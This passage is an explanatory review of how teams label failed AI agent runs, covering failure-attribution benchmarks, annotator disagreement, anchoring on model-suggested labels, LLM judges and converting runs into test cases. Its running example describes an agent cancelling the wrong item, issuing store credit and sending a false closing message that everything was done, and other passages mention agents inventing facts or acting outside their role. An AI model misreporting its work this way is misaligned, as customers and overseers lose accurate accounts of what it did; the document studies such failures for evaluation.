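| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first error | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half of the log with the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |
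| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best score for finding the step that went wrong, 14.2%, is hardly better than guessing. Scores also differ greatly between the two kinds of run, which the average doesn't show. On the long runs, reading one step at a time found 7% to 9% of the steps that went wrong, while guessing would find 4%. The methods were more useful for spotting patterns. All three correctly identified the Magentic-One agent most often at fault, even though they were wrong about many individual runs.

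Scores on Who&When have since risen. With the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *LongRCA Bench* reports 30% to 36% for five existing methods, including the three above, and 41.8% for a new one. The paper counts every run equally, but that alone would raise the 14.2% only to about 16.5%, so it explains only a small part of the increase.

Scores may not have much room to keep rising. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the same 184 failures in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the log. The logs record what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it was given. If an agent repeats a wrong figure, a developer reading the log can't tell whether the agent invented it or received it from someone else.

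### Where annotators disagree in long runs

*LongRCA Bench* measured the disagreement that Who&When did not. Its 1,140 failed runs come from travel planning (60%), web tasks, software repair, command-line tasks and services such as deliveries. Half of the runs continue for 48 steps or more after the labelled error, and 28% for more than 100.

The annotators were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science, who typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run. They could navigate the run using a model's summaries of what happened, which contained no opinion about the cause. For each run, they named the responsible role, such as the planner or the web-browsing agent, and the earliest step to introduce an error that contributed to the failure and was never corrected. If a worker followed a manager's instruction that already contained the error, the annotators labeled the instruction.

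After a practice round, 294 runs received labels from two or three people, which gives 310 pairs to compare.

| Pairs of annotators | Same step | Within five steps | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 310 pairs | 40.3% | 50.3% | 5 steps |
| 205 pairs who named the same role | 59.0% | 67.3% | 0 steps |
| 105 pairs who named different roles | 3.8% | 17.1% | 42 steps |

The pairs agreed on the role 66.1% of the time. When they chose different steps, only 17% of those choices were within five steps of each other. In 38% of all pairs, the two choices were more than 20 steps apart. The annotators evidently disagreed about what caused the failure, so counting nearby steps as a match does little to resolve their disagreement.

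Agreement in the practice round was even lower, at 53.7% for the role and 24.7% for the step. The annotators and the rules stayed the same, so practice probably helped, but the practice round used different runs, which may have been harder.

The team made the gold labels by keeping the choices annotators agreed on and asking two experts to settle the rest. It then rechecked all 1,200 runs and dropped 60 because the cause was still ambiguous or the label was invalid or poorly supported. However, 747 of the 1,041 runs labelled after the practice round had only one annotator, so only the recheck could have caught labels in those runs that a second annotator would have disputed.

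In one of the team's own examples, the annotators chose a plausible step, but correcting it might not have changed the result. An agent planning a three-day trip on a $1,200 budget read nightly room prices as totals for two nights, and the annotators labeled this step. A later agent fixed an arithmetic error in the food budget but not the room price, and flights and lodging actually came to $1,230. However, the benchmark's scoring program had failed the run for commonsense errors and never ran its budget check. A developer would still want to know about the misread prices.

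### What a score of 24% means

The best method on these runs is RCTA, which the team designed. A language model summarises the log section by section and flags suspicious steps. The method then retrieves the original text of those steps and any earlier instructions between agents. The model uses this text to decide whether the error was already in an instruction or arose when an agent carried it out.

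With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RCTA matched the gold label on 24.1% of the steps, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method. It named the right role in 51.1% of the runs, which is only 10.8 points above the 40.3% that would result from always naming the role most often at fault in each source.

Stronger models helped only a little. On a subset of 200 runs, RCTA scored between 27% and 31.5% with four large models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The same models scored 7.5% to 17% when given the whole log instead. In a separate test on the subset, the text that RCTA retrieved contained the labelled step in 63% of runs, but the final answer was right in only 28%, so the model chose the wrong step in more than half of the runs where the retrieved text included the labelled one.

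People do not reach 100% either, so the 24% should not be compared with a perfect score. Two annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of these runs, and the team normally keeps a step that both chose, so both match the gold label. In the other 59.7%, they chose different steps, so at most one of them could match. The average annotator therefore matched the gold label on at most 40.3% + ½ × 59.7%, or about 70% of the runs. If the experts had rejected both choices in every dispute, the figure would be about 40%. The true figure is somewhere between the two, compared with 21.8% for RCTA on the same runs.

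The team also compared the methods with people more directly, by scoring them against individual annotators' choices. They drew one person's label at random for each of the 294 runs and repeated this 10,000 times. RCTA matched the chosen person 23.5% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 40.3% of the time, so by this measure RCTA is a little more than halfway to human performance.

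RCTA came first in all 10,000 draws, so its lead over the other methods doesn't depend on whose labels the team used. Its absolute score is harder to interpret, since a careful annotator might have given some of the answers marked wrong. When the team applied RCTA three times to the same 30 runs, any two attempts chose the same step only 50% to 57% of the time.

One remedy is to accept several plausible failure steps per run. *LongRCA Bench* mentions another 2026 dataset, MP-Bench, that does this. If a dataset has only one label per run, researchers can at least publish the agreement between people next to the models' scores.

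### Blaming the mistake or the missed check

Some of the disagreement could disappear if all datasets used the same rule. Suppose the shop in the toaster run had a second agent to check each cancellation, and it approved this one. *LongRCA Bench* would label step 4, because the error began there and, under its rules, a missed check does not replace the original mistake. Chen and colleagues would label the second agent's check instead.

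The TraceElephant dataset contains 220 failed runs. The goal is to find the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, meaning that every possible continuation from there ends in failure. A wrong cancellation doesn't yet make failure inevitable if a checker is supposed to catch it. Each rule is useful, since a developer who wants the agent to stop picking the wrong item needs to find step 4, while one who wants to know why the safeguard failed needs to find the check.

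It is hard to tell from a log when failure became "inevitable". If the shop's software lets the agent restore a cancelled item, the toaster run could still have succeeded after step 4, and even after step 7 if the agent could take back the store credit. An annotator has to know what the tools allow and how much recovery to expect from the agent. The choice of rule can noticeably change which step gets labelled. In Zhao and colleagues' coding runs, the typical point past recovery came about five steps after the typical decisive error.

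The TraceElephant annotators, working independently, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. If that alpha counts only exact matches, two annotators chose the same step in roughly two-thirds of the runs, far more often than in *LongRCA Bench*. The runs were much shorter, averaging 20 to 30 language model calls in two of the three systems, and the annotators could see what each agent had been shown.

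Chen and colleagues also tested how much the missing context matters to a model. Here the model could search the log and had the correct answer to the task:

| What the model had | Component found | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, inputs and system details | 66% | 30% |
| All of this, plus the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

Recording the inputs nearly doubled the score for steps, which makes it one of the easiest improvements a team can make before it labels anything. Letting the model rerun the system, which comes close to the test Zhang and colleagues imagined, added only three points, or about seven runs, a gain small enough to be chance. But the score measures agreement with the experts, so if a rerun showed that repairing a step other than the one they chose would have saved the run, the model would still lose the point for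 choosing that step.

Early mistakes were hardest to find. In the Magentic-One runs, the model found 8% of the labelled steps in the first third of the run and 52% in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until something later goes wrong, while late failures tend to leave an error message or contradiction nearby.

### Sorting errors into types

Teams need to know what kind of error to fix as well as where a run failed, so annotators classify errors using a taxonomy, a fixed list of error types. One widely used taxonomy is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. It lists 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems, and later researchers report that its evidence comes from more than 1,600 runs across seven frameworks. MAST concentrates on how agents reason and coordinate, so it barely covers failures such as a server that stops responding.

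Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, added such technical failures and attached each error to a particular step. Their taxonomy has three branches:

| Branch | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Invented facts, misread tool results, wrong choice of tool, badly formatted output, ignored instructions |
| System execution | Missing permissions, rate limits, timeouts, faulty tool definitions |
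| Planning and coordination | Forgotten context, needless repeated calls, drifting from the goal |

Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked every error they found in 148 runs, not just the one that caused the failure. They found 841 errors, nearly six per run. Badly formatted output and ignored instructions made up 42% of them. System errors were rare but can end a run, so a list of only the most frequent errors would leave out some of the most harmful.

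The high agreement reported in *TRAIL* measures something different from the figures above, because reviewers were checking a colleague's labels and didn't have to find the errors independently. They reviewed 63 of the runs and changed the labels on about 5% of the steps. About 70% of the steps in the collection have no error marked, and a reviewer can easily leave such a step unchanged even if it contains an error that both the annotator and the reviewer missed.

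Some of the types are also hard to tell apart. An annotator could label the store credit in the toaster run as ignoring an instruction or as drifting from the goal. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, found a step in *TRAIL* that carries both labels for the same behaviour. They also found a run in which the agent repeatedly called a tool with malformed input. In two places, the annotators marked the tool's step as the error, and in the next two they marked the model's step that produced the input.

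Such inconsistencies limit any score on *TRAIL*, but scores have risen sharply. In May 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the step and the type of about 11% of errors. This is the average of its results on research questions (GAIA) and software repairs (SWE-bench). In September 2025, *AgentCompass* (Kartik, Sapra and colleagues, 2025) reported a system that plans its analysis before carrying it out. Madvil and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 judge each step separately and added checks on the run as a whole, such as whether the agent had kept to its plan.

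| Evaluator | Research runs | Software runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole log in one prompt | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| Kartik and colleagues | 23.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4, whole log in one prompt | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| Madvil and colleagues, using GPT-5.4 | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The last two rows use the same model, so the way of reading the log accounts for most of the improvement. But these percentages are shares of the errors the evaluator reported, so an evaluator that reports only the two most obvious errors in a run can score 100% while missing four others. Madvil and colleagues also report a score for error types that penalises missed errors. On that score, the improvement over GPT-5.4 in one prompt is much smaller, from 0.43 to 0.55 on the research runs and from 0.50 to 0.70 on the software runs. Both teams work for companies that build evaluation tools.

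Judging one step at a time works well here but badly on *LongRCA Bench*, where it found 5.3% of the labelled steps, compared with 7.6% for reading the whole log at once. This is probably because the tasks differ. A malformed tool call can be visible in a single step, but deciding which error came first and went unrepaired requires reading the rest of the run.

How much of the run someone has to read also depends on the type of error. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) divides hallucinations (claims and actions that the evidence or the task doesn't support) into five types. Its dataset, Trajel, has 225 runs by teams of agents that handle industrial equipment.

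| Type | What goes wrong | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | A claim contradicts the data | The step itself |
| Referential | The agent cites a result that never appeared | The earlier steps |
| Logical | A conclusion doesn't follow from its premises | The earlier steps |
| Procedural | The agent skips or invents a required step | The prescribed procedure |
| Scope | An agent acts outside its role | The description of each role |

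Procedural errors were the most common, at 38.5% of those identified. An annotator who has the log but not the procedure can't see them. Almost half of the runs with hallucinations had more than one type, so a form that records only one type per run would lose information about many of these runs.

An LLM judge and human reviewers, who did not see its answers, labelled the same runs. They agreed on whether a run contained any hallucination with a kappa of 0.456, well below the 0.71 for Ma and colleagues' judge on whether runs succeeded. According to counts worked out from the published totals, the judge and the reviewers agreed on about 79% of the runs. The judge flagged 141 of the 153 runs in which people found a hallucination, but the kappa was low because it also flagged 36 of the 71 in which they found none. Badave and colleagues report that even detectors with high accuracy on this yes/no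 question misclassify the subtlest types of hallucination.

### Grading the judge's explanation

People can also check errors that a judge has already reported. For *Counsel*, Pisupati and colleagues had three LLM judges read 225 customer-service and data-science runs step by step, without seeing later steps, and explain each error they found. Annotators who could see the whole run then gave each critique one of three labels: the location and reasoning are both right, the location is right but the reasoning is poor, or the judge should not have flagged the step.

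| Judge | Critiques | Location right | Location and reasoning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |

These percentages are calculated from the published counts. Pisupati and colleagues give about 88% and 65% for the strongest judge, which is close to Qwen3's result on the customer-service runs of one of the two agents. By either set of figures, even the better judges often find a real error but explain it badly. A developer who follows such a critique would look in the right place but might fix the wrong thing. The explanations also need checking before anyone uses them as training data.

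The annotators agreed with an alpha of 0.78 on the 15 runs that all three labelled. This is higher than the 0.64 for TraceElephant's steps, but the task is easier. An annotator who is shown step 4 and told that the agent picked the wrong item only has to check that claim, while the annotators in *LongRCA Bench* had to find one step among 156 and rule out the others.

This approach cannot show how many errors the judges missed. To save time, annotators reviewed only the steps that a judge had flagged, and they skipped any run without a flag. For example, if a judge flags only the false closing message at step 8 of the toaster run and the annotator agrees, the judge has a perfect record, even though it missed the wrong cancellation and the wrong refund method.

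Comparing the judges shows some of the errors they missed. Annotators accepted the location of 362 critiques from GPT-OSS-120B at high effort and 216 from Qwen3. Qwen3 has slightly better percentages in the table, but if both judges evaluated the same steps, it failed to flag at least 146 steps where GPT-OSS-120B had found a real error. Errors that all three judges missed don't appear in the data.

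To estimate how many errors the judges miss, a team needs people to read a random sample of the steps that no judge flagged, including steps from runs without any flags. If a judge leaves 5,000 steps unflagged and people find errors in 6 of a random 200, it has probably missed about 150 errors, but with so few found, the true number could easily be half or twice that.

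## Studies of how annotators work, with and without machine help

How a team organises labelling affects the labels it gets. People revise their standards as they grade, and they tend to accept labels that a model suggests. In one experiment, 40% of a model's labels matched the majority choice when annotators had not seen them, and more than 80% matched when they had.

### Standards that change during grading

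In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade outputs and found that many did not know what a good output looked like before they read any. A team that writes its grading rules before reading outputs assumes that it already knows this.

The participants had all built products on language models. Each spent up to 40 minutes thinking aloud while using EvalGen, a tool that suggests grading criteria, has the user mark outputs as good or bad, and picks the automated checks that best match those marks. The outputs were lists of well-known people and organisations that GPT-3.5 had extracted from 100 tweets.

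Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them at first failed any list with an entry that wasn't a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*: people need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out the criteria by grading. One participant twice gave a bad mark just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

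The same could happen with the toaster run. A reviewer who at first checks only the item and the refund might later read a run where the agent gets both right but asks for the customer's order number three times. If the reviewer decides that repeated questions matter too, the verdicts on earlier runs will have been based on an outdated rule.

The study shows that criteria drift happens, but the team did not report how many marks participants would have changed, so it does not show how much drift affects the labels. The outputs were also much shorter than agent runs. Shankar and colleagues argue that drift would continue however long people graded, since new outputs keep raising new questions, but no participant graded for long enough to test this.

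In a later study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used a web-browsing agent for tasks such as ordering a pizza. Seven changed what they wanted after seeing some of the agent's work, for instance by adding dishes once they saw the menu. This supports the idea that people discover their standards as they go. However, these participants were changing their own requests, which an annotator reading someone else's run can't do.

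Some changes in grading are just inconsistency. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), a study of methods for reducing demographic framing in text, one annotator unknowingly rated some items twice. The two ratings were identical 54% of the time and within one point 86% of the time. A team can use hidden repeats to look for drift. If the second ratings are mostly stricter than the first, the annotator's standard has probably changed, whereas changes in both directions suggest inconsistency.

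### One expert or several annotators

In their guide *AI Evals*, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who also led the EvalGen study, recommend giving one person the final say. This "benevolent dictator" is a domain expert who understands the users, marks outputs pass or fail, and writes notes on what went wrong. They think evaluating a product should turn the team's judgment of a good experience into something it can measure. On this view, the label records a decision about what the product should do, and somebody has to make that decision. They describe their advice as strong opinions about what works in most cases, and they don't test it against other arrangements.

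Researchers who publish datasets usually want several people to label at least some of the runs independently, because one person's verdict doesn't show whether someone else with the same instructions would have reached it. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) had a second annotator label a sample of failures without seeing the earlier labels. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-language models, gave prospective annotators an exam and assigned panels of experts to different criteria. It used extra annotators for the most subjective criteria because two opinions did not give a stable average.

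A single expert is a better choice than several annotators when a team is still learning how its agent fails and one person has the authority to set the standard. If the shop's head of customer service decides that store credit is never acceptable when a customer asks for a refund to her card, a vote among three annotators adds little. The expert can also change the rule the same afternoon. At 20 minutes a run, labeling 100 runs takes one person about 33 hours, while having three people label every run takes 100 hours in total.

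Using several annotators is worth the cost when other people will rely on the labels, as with a published benchmark, or when users reasonably disagree about what is good. It also lets a team measure how much people agree with each other, which the team needs to know to interpret an LLM judge's score.

The two approaches can be combined. One expert writes the rules and labels every run, then a colleague labels a random sample of 30 without seeing the expert's verdicts. Their disagreements will show where the expert is using rules that aren't written down. After they discuss these cases, the expert can settle them and rewrite the rules, but the team should report the agreement from before the discussion.

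### From free notes to fixed categories

Teams that don't yet know what kinds of failure to look for often use *open coding*, a method from qualitative research. People don't fix the categories until they have read some runs, which allows for criteria drift. Husain and Shankar describe a version for product teams, and Li and colleagues describe a more formal one for research. The procedure below combines the two.

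1. **Read runs and describe the failures freely.** Husain and Shankar suggest a varied pool of about 100 runs, with at least the first 30 read without a model's suggestions. The reader notes anything that makes the product less useful and doesn't yet look for the cause. Notes on the toaster run might say "cancelled the toaster, not the kettle", "gave store credit" and "said everything was done". A reader who is short of time can record only the first failure, since later ones may follow from it.
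2. **Group the notes.** "Cancelled the toaster, not the kettle" might join "changed the address on the wrong order" in a group called "acted on the wrong record". The reader then counts the failures in each group. Researchers call this *axial coding*.
3. **Fix the categories.** Each one gets a definition, examples and a rule for borderline cases. Li and colleagues merged labels that described the same mechanism and split failures that looked alike but had different causes or repairs. For example, a tool call can fail because the agent invented an argument or because the outside service was down, and only the agent's mistake calls for a change to the agent.
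4. **Label the runs again.** The early notes were written before the categories existed, so the reader goes back over those runs with the finished list. If a new type of failure keeps turning up that fits nowhere, the list changes and the earlier runs need another look.

The reader can stop when new runs no longer add or change categories. Li and colleagues built their first list of failure types from 397 failures described in research papers, then tried it on 1,196 failures from the software-hosting site GitHub and ended with 65 types.

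The researchers' first attempts at consistent labelling reached a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous borderline cases, so they rewrote the definitions and rules. In a later check on 150 GitHub failures, two people working independently reached 0.65 for the type of failure. The figures come from different samples, so better rules may not explain the whole increase, but agreement in the pilot was too low to justify labelling everything with the original rules.

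The procedure can easily miss rare failures. A problem that affects 1% of runs has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. The counts from step 2 can also mislead, because after the first 30 runs Husain and Shankar let a model search for more examples of the failures already found. This helps the reader understand those failures but makes them look more common than they are. A team that wants to know how often each type occurs has to label a random sample.

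### Summaries and better displays

Machine help can simply mean making a run easier to read. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a display for long runs and reports a test of it with eight people. Each participant answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing viewer. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the existing viewer. Participants also answered some types of question about a minute faster with AgentGUI.

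Those questions mostly asked people to find information, such as what files the agent had produced. Deciding whether the agent was right is harder. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' pizza task, the agent's log listed three items in the cart, and a participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In another task, the agent had to compare the cost of aquarium passes and daily tickets. Six times it could not find a child's price and estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed.

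The team then tried three ways of summarising finished runs with 12 people, most of whom had taken part before. This is how often they recognised a wrong answer as wrong and a right answer as right:

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Written answer with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

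Each format was used with different tasks, so some of the differences between formats may reflect how hard the tasks were. But the participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. Several accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the toaster run would show the same steps as a good run: an identity check, an order lookup, a cancellation and a refund.

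For the last study, the team built a new display around requirements and assumptions. Another test with 12 people gave these effects, measured as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation:

| Outcome | Effect of the new display (g) |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when an error was missed | 0.85 |

People found errors faster but judged the answers only slightly better, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The study had few participants, so the true effect on accuracy could be noticeably larger or even negative. Teams that use summaries should therefore test them on runs with known errors rather than rely on annotators' opinions of the tool.

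### Suggested labels that people confirm

A model can also propose the label itself, but annotators may then stay close to the first answer they see, a tendency called *anchoring*. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured anchoring in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, the workers read 200 quotes from community conversations about health and vaccines and chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quote. Some groups saw GPT-4's labels and could reject them, while a control group saw none.

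| | No suggestions | GPT-4's labels shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the human labels changed. Agreement among the annotators also rose, because they had all seen the same suggestions. A team that looked only at agreement would have concluded that its labels had become more reliable.

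Some of the labels may have improved, since a suggestion can remind people of an option they overlooked. The experiment had no independent set of correct answers, so it can't show whether the labels improved. Either way, a model's score against labels that its own suggestions influenced is not an independent test of the model.

The same effect could hide a judge's worst errors. In the earlier example, a judge passes 15 of 40 failed runs. If annotators see its verdicts, they might correct all five successes it wrongly failed but overturn only five of the 15 wrong passes. The other ten failures would then enter the gold labels as successes, and the judge would appear to catch 25 of 30 failures (83%) when it really catches 25 of 40 (62.5%).

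Anchoring might matter less when there is a clear right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had supplied the figures, but had planted the errors themselves. People caught 82% of the misspelled numbers and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of the errors they could find only by applying the definitions in the instructions. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

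Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy did not fall. A form that asks for a corrected outcome after every "fail" could likewise make annotators more willing to pass a bad run. One way to avoid this is to collect all the verdicts first and have someone else write the corrections. In the same experiment, a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, and people who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it.

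Suggestions can save time. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found that they cut the average time to label a video from 190 to 146 seconds, or 23%. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant for checking court cases raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time on most legal requirements by 24% to 34%. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, took 22% to 45% longer with GPT-4's suggestions, although they spent part of that added time answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

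Help from the assistant improved accuracy in the court study, perhaps because reviewers could check its citations against the case file. Annotators had no such file for the vaccine quotes, though the studies also differ in many other ways. Beck and colleagues' results fit this explanation, as does the experience reported in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents. In that study, models were most useful for labels that the researchers could check in the code and least useful for judging intent.

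None of these experiments tested suggested labels on agent runs. If the 23% saving carried over, a team labelling 200 runs at 20 minutes each would save about 15 hours. That saving is worthwhile when the team is looking for bugs to fix, since a missed failure means one fewer bug report, but not when it is measuring the model that made the suggestions. Pointing annotators to evidence, such as the item number in step 4, is probably safer than suggesting a verdict, because they can check the number against the order.

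Teams can limit anchoring in several ways, though these studies did not test them. Husain and Shankar's rule is that the expert reads 30 runs unaided, which lets them form a view before seeing a model's suggestions. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* had reviewers check the code itself as well as the model's reasons. A team can also hide the suggestions on a random fifth of its runs. If annotators agree with the model much more often when they can see its labels, the difference is a measure of anchoring. The team can also use the labels made without suggestions for testing.

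### Models as annotators

Some teams let models do the labelling and report how often the models agree. *Annotrace*, the labelling tool by Huang and colleagues, can have a model answer the same questions about a run as a human annotator. Two models that labelled the same six runs agreed on 20 of 22 answers (91%, kappa 0.82). The sample is small and, more importantly, nobody compared these answers with a person's. The tool did match an earlier hand-built project on all 235 units it was meant to find, but that test checked where each unit begins and ends, not whether the agent's work in it was correct.

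Two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, as Schroeder and colleagues' data show. Measured against the labels of people who had seen no suggestions, GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44. Against GPT-4's labels, Llama scored 0.62. Anyone who checked one model only against the other would have overestimated how well it matched people. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also warns that agreement among model judges is not enough to validate them.

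Agreement between a person and a model can also be inflated. On the GitHub failures, Li and colleagues' main annotator had a kappa of 0.81 with a model but only 0.65 with a second person. Anchoring may have contributed, because the team used a model to suggest candidate labels. However, the two kappas came from different samples, and on the failures from research papers both kappas were 0.72.

A human reviewer helps, but it matters which labels the reviewer checks. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to label 1,821 runs from text games, simulated households, shopping and other tasks. When both models marked a serious failure in roughly the same place, they agreed on its type with a kappa between 0.23 and 0.64, depending on the task. A human expert then settled their conflicts over serious failures.

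This procedure catches a mistake that only one model makes but misses one that both make, because the expert only settles conflicts between them. Both models also started from the same draft, written by a rule-based program, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later judged other models' explanations against these labels, so the same error could have affected both the reference answers and the scores. As with the steps that no judge flagged in *Counsel*, a person would have to check a random sample to find shared mistakes.

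In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of models as long-term personal assistants, people did check every model-written failure label across all 144 runs. That is a stronger safeguard, but seeing the model's labels could still have anchored the reviewers' judgments. The published agreement is again between two models.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, relied on a model even more heavily. Claude read 95 failed runs, 88 of them from the Who&When dataset, and filled in a 38-field form for each. A trial on 20 runs revealed 14 places where the categories didn't fit, so the researchers revised the form. Using a model as the annotator evidently doesn't remove the need to read runs before finalizing the rules.

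The team has no measurement of how often people would agree with Claude's labels. It does compare the step where Claude thought the error began with the decisive error chosen by Who&When's human annotators:

| Claude's step compared with the human label | Runs (of 88) |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40 |
| Earlier | 37 |
| Later | 11 |

Claude's step and the human-labeled step were at most one apart in 52 runs, or 59%. Claude chose a later step than the human label in only a few runs. Wang and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because they asked Claude for the earliest deviation that led to the failure, which can come before the decisive error. But the test is lenient, because an annotator that always chose step 1 would never be later than the human label.

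In the study's most striking result, Claude found that evidence contradicting the agent's mistake appeared before the run ended in 72% of the failed runs, and that no agent acted on it in 88% of those. Both percentages depend on Claude's reading alone, so people would need to label some of the same runs before anyone could rely on them.

While Claude was labelling the runs, the researchers noticed that many ended in the same way, so they searched the text of the whole dataset. In 26 of the 58 long Who&When runs, a content filter had stopped the system's lead agent, and in 25 of these the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had blamed an agent other than the lead in 21 of those 25 runs. That agent may well have made an earlier mistake, but a label that names only an agent and a step can't show that the software supplied the answer.

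## Audits of evaluation sets and how labelled runs become test cases

An agent may fail a test because the test itself is flawed. Engineers who reread 138 coding tasks that a strong model often failed found serious flaws in 59% of them. In a widely used set of 50 airline customer-service tasks, 24 have known errors. Many of these flaws arise when someone turns past work into a test, for example by writing an answer key that accepts only one of several good answers.

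### Testing agents and testing judges

A labelled run can go into two kinds of evaluation set, which people often confuse because both produce a percentage.

| | Task set | Judge test set |
|---|---|---|
| What the team stores | Starting data, request and check | Finished run and gold label |
| What it tests | An agent, which attempts the task afresh | A judge, which reads the old run |
| Question for the toaster example | Does the new agent cancel the kettle? | Does the judge notice that the kettle wasn't cancelled? |
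| Several runs of one task | One case is usually enough | Useful, especially if some succeed and others fail |
| Main cause of ageing | Tools, policies or websites change | Agents begin to fail in new ways |

To build a task set, the team keeps the customer's request and discards the agent's eight steps. To build a judge test set, it keeps all eight steps, including the false closing message, with the label "fail". SWE-bench, τ-bench and WebArena are task sets, while *AgentRewardBench* and *OSReward* are judge test sets.

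Rescoring the old toaster run after changing the agent wouldn't test the new agent, which didn't produce that run. A practitioner's guide, *Evaluating AI Agents in Production*, warns against this and recommends running the current agent on the stored request instead.

### Turning the toaster run into a test

The team first chooses a run with a clear right answer. The toaster run qualifies because cancelling the wrong item is clearly a mistake. If annotators disagreed about whether store credit was acceptable, someone with authority over refunds would have to decide before the run could become a test case.

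Next, the team restores the data as it stood before step 1. A copy of the database from that moment is better than the log, which shows only what the agent looked up and may omit the customer's other orders or a second card. The test also needs a fixed date. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a results page for the τ-bench airline tasks, lists its reasons for excluding tasks, which include past dates that make the requested action impossible.

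The copy contains a real person's details, so the team replaces her name, address, card number and order number with invented ones, using the same replacements throughout. The cleaned copy must keep whatever triggered the mistake. The agent took the first item on the order, so the toaster must stay first. It helps to run the old agent several times on the cleaned case. If it never repeats the mistake, either the cleaning removed the trigger or the mistake is rare.

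Then the team writes down the request and any facts the customer would give if asked, since a language model will probably play her part. People often leave out such facts. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench and found too little detail in 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones. In one, the customer pays with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one. The toaster request should therefore specify which card gets the refund.

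The test uses the corrected outcome as its check. Besides checking the kettle, the toaster and the money, it should confirm that the agent changed no other orders. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing the data that should stay the same as well as the data that should change. The test should also confirm that the identity check came before the cancellation, as the shop's policy requires.

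The agent should be free to do everything else in any order that works. One τ-bench airline task involves changing a flight, a passenger and a baggage allowance, and its answer key listed a single sequence. Cuadron and colleagues replaced it with three. The team should decide whether to allow other alternatives before it sees which agents use them. For example, an agent could cancel the whole order and place a new one for the toaster, which might delay the delivery.

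Three quick trials can expose a bad check. A hand-written correct solution should pass, and both the original toaster run and an agent that does nothing should fail.

If 40 customers hit the same bug, the team needs only one or two of their runs. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* suggests keeping one case per group of similar failures, with links to the rest. A second case with the kettle listed first is worth adding here, because an agent that always cancels the second item would pass the original test.

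Finally, the team records the versions of the test, the agent's instructions and the scoring code, so that it can tell whether a change in score came from the agent. It also hides some cases from developers while they fix the agent. Cases from the same bug are either all hidden or all visible.

### SWE-bench Verified, before and after

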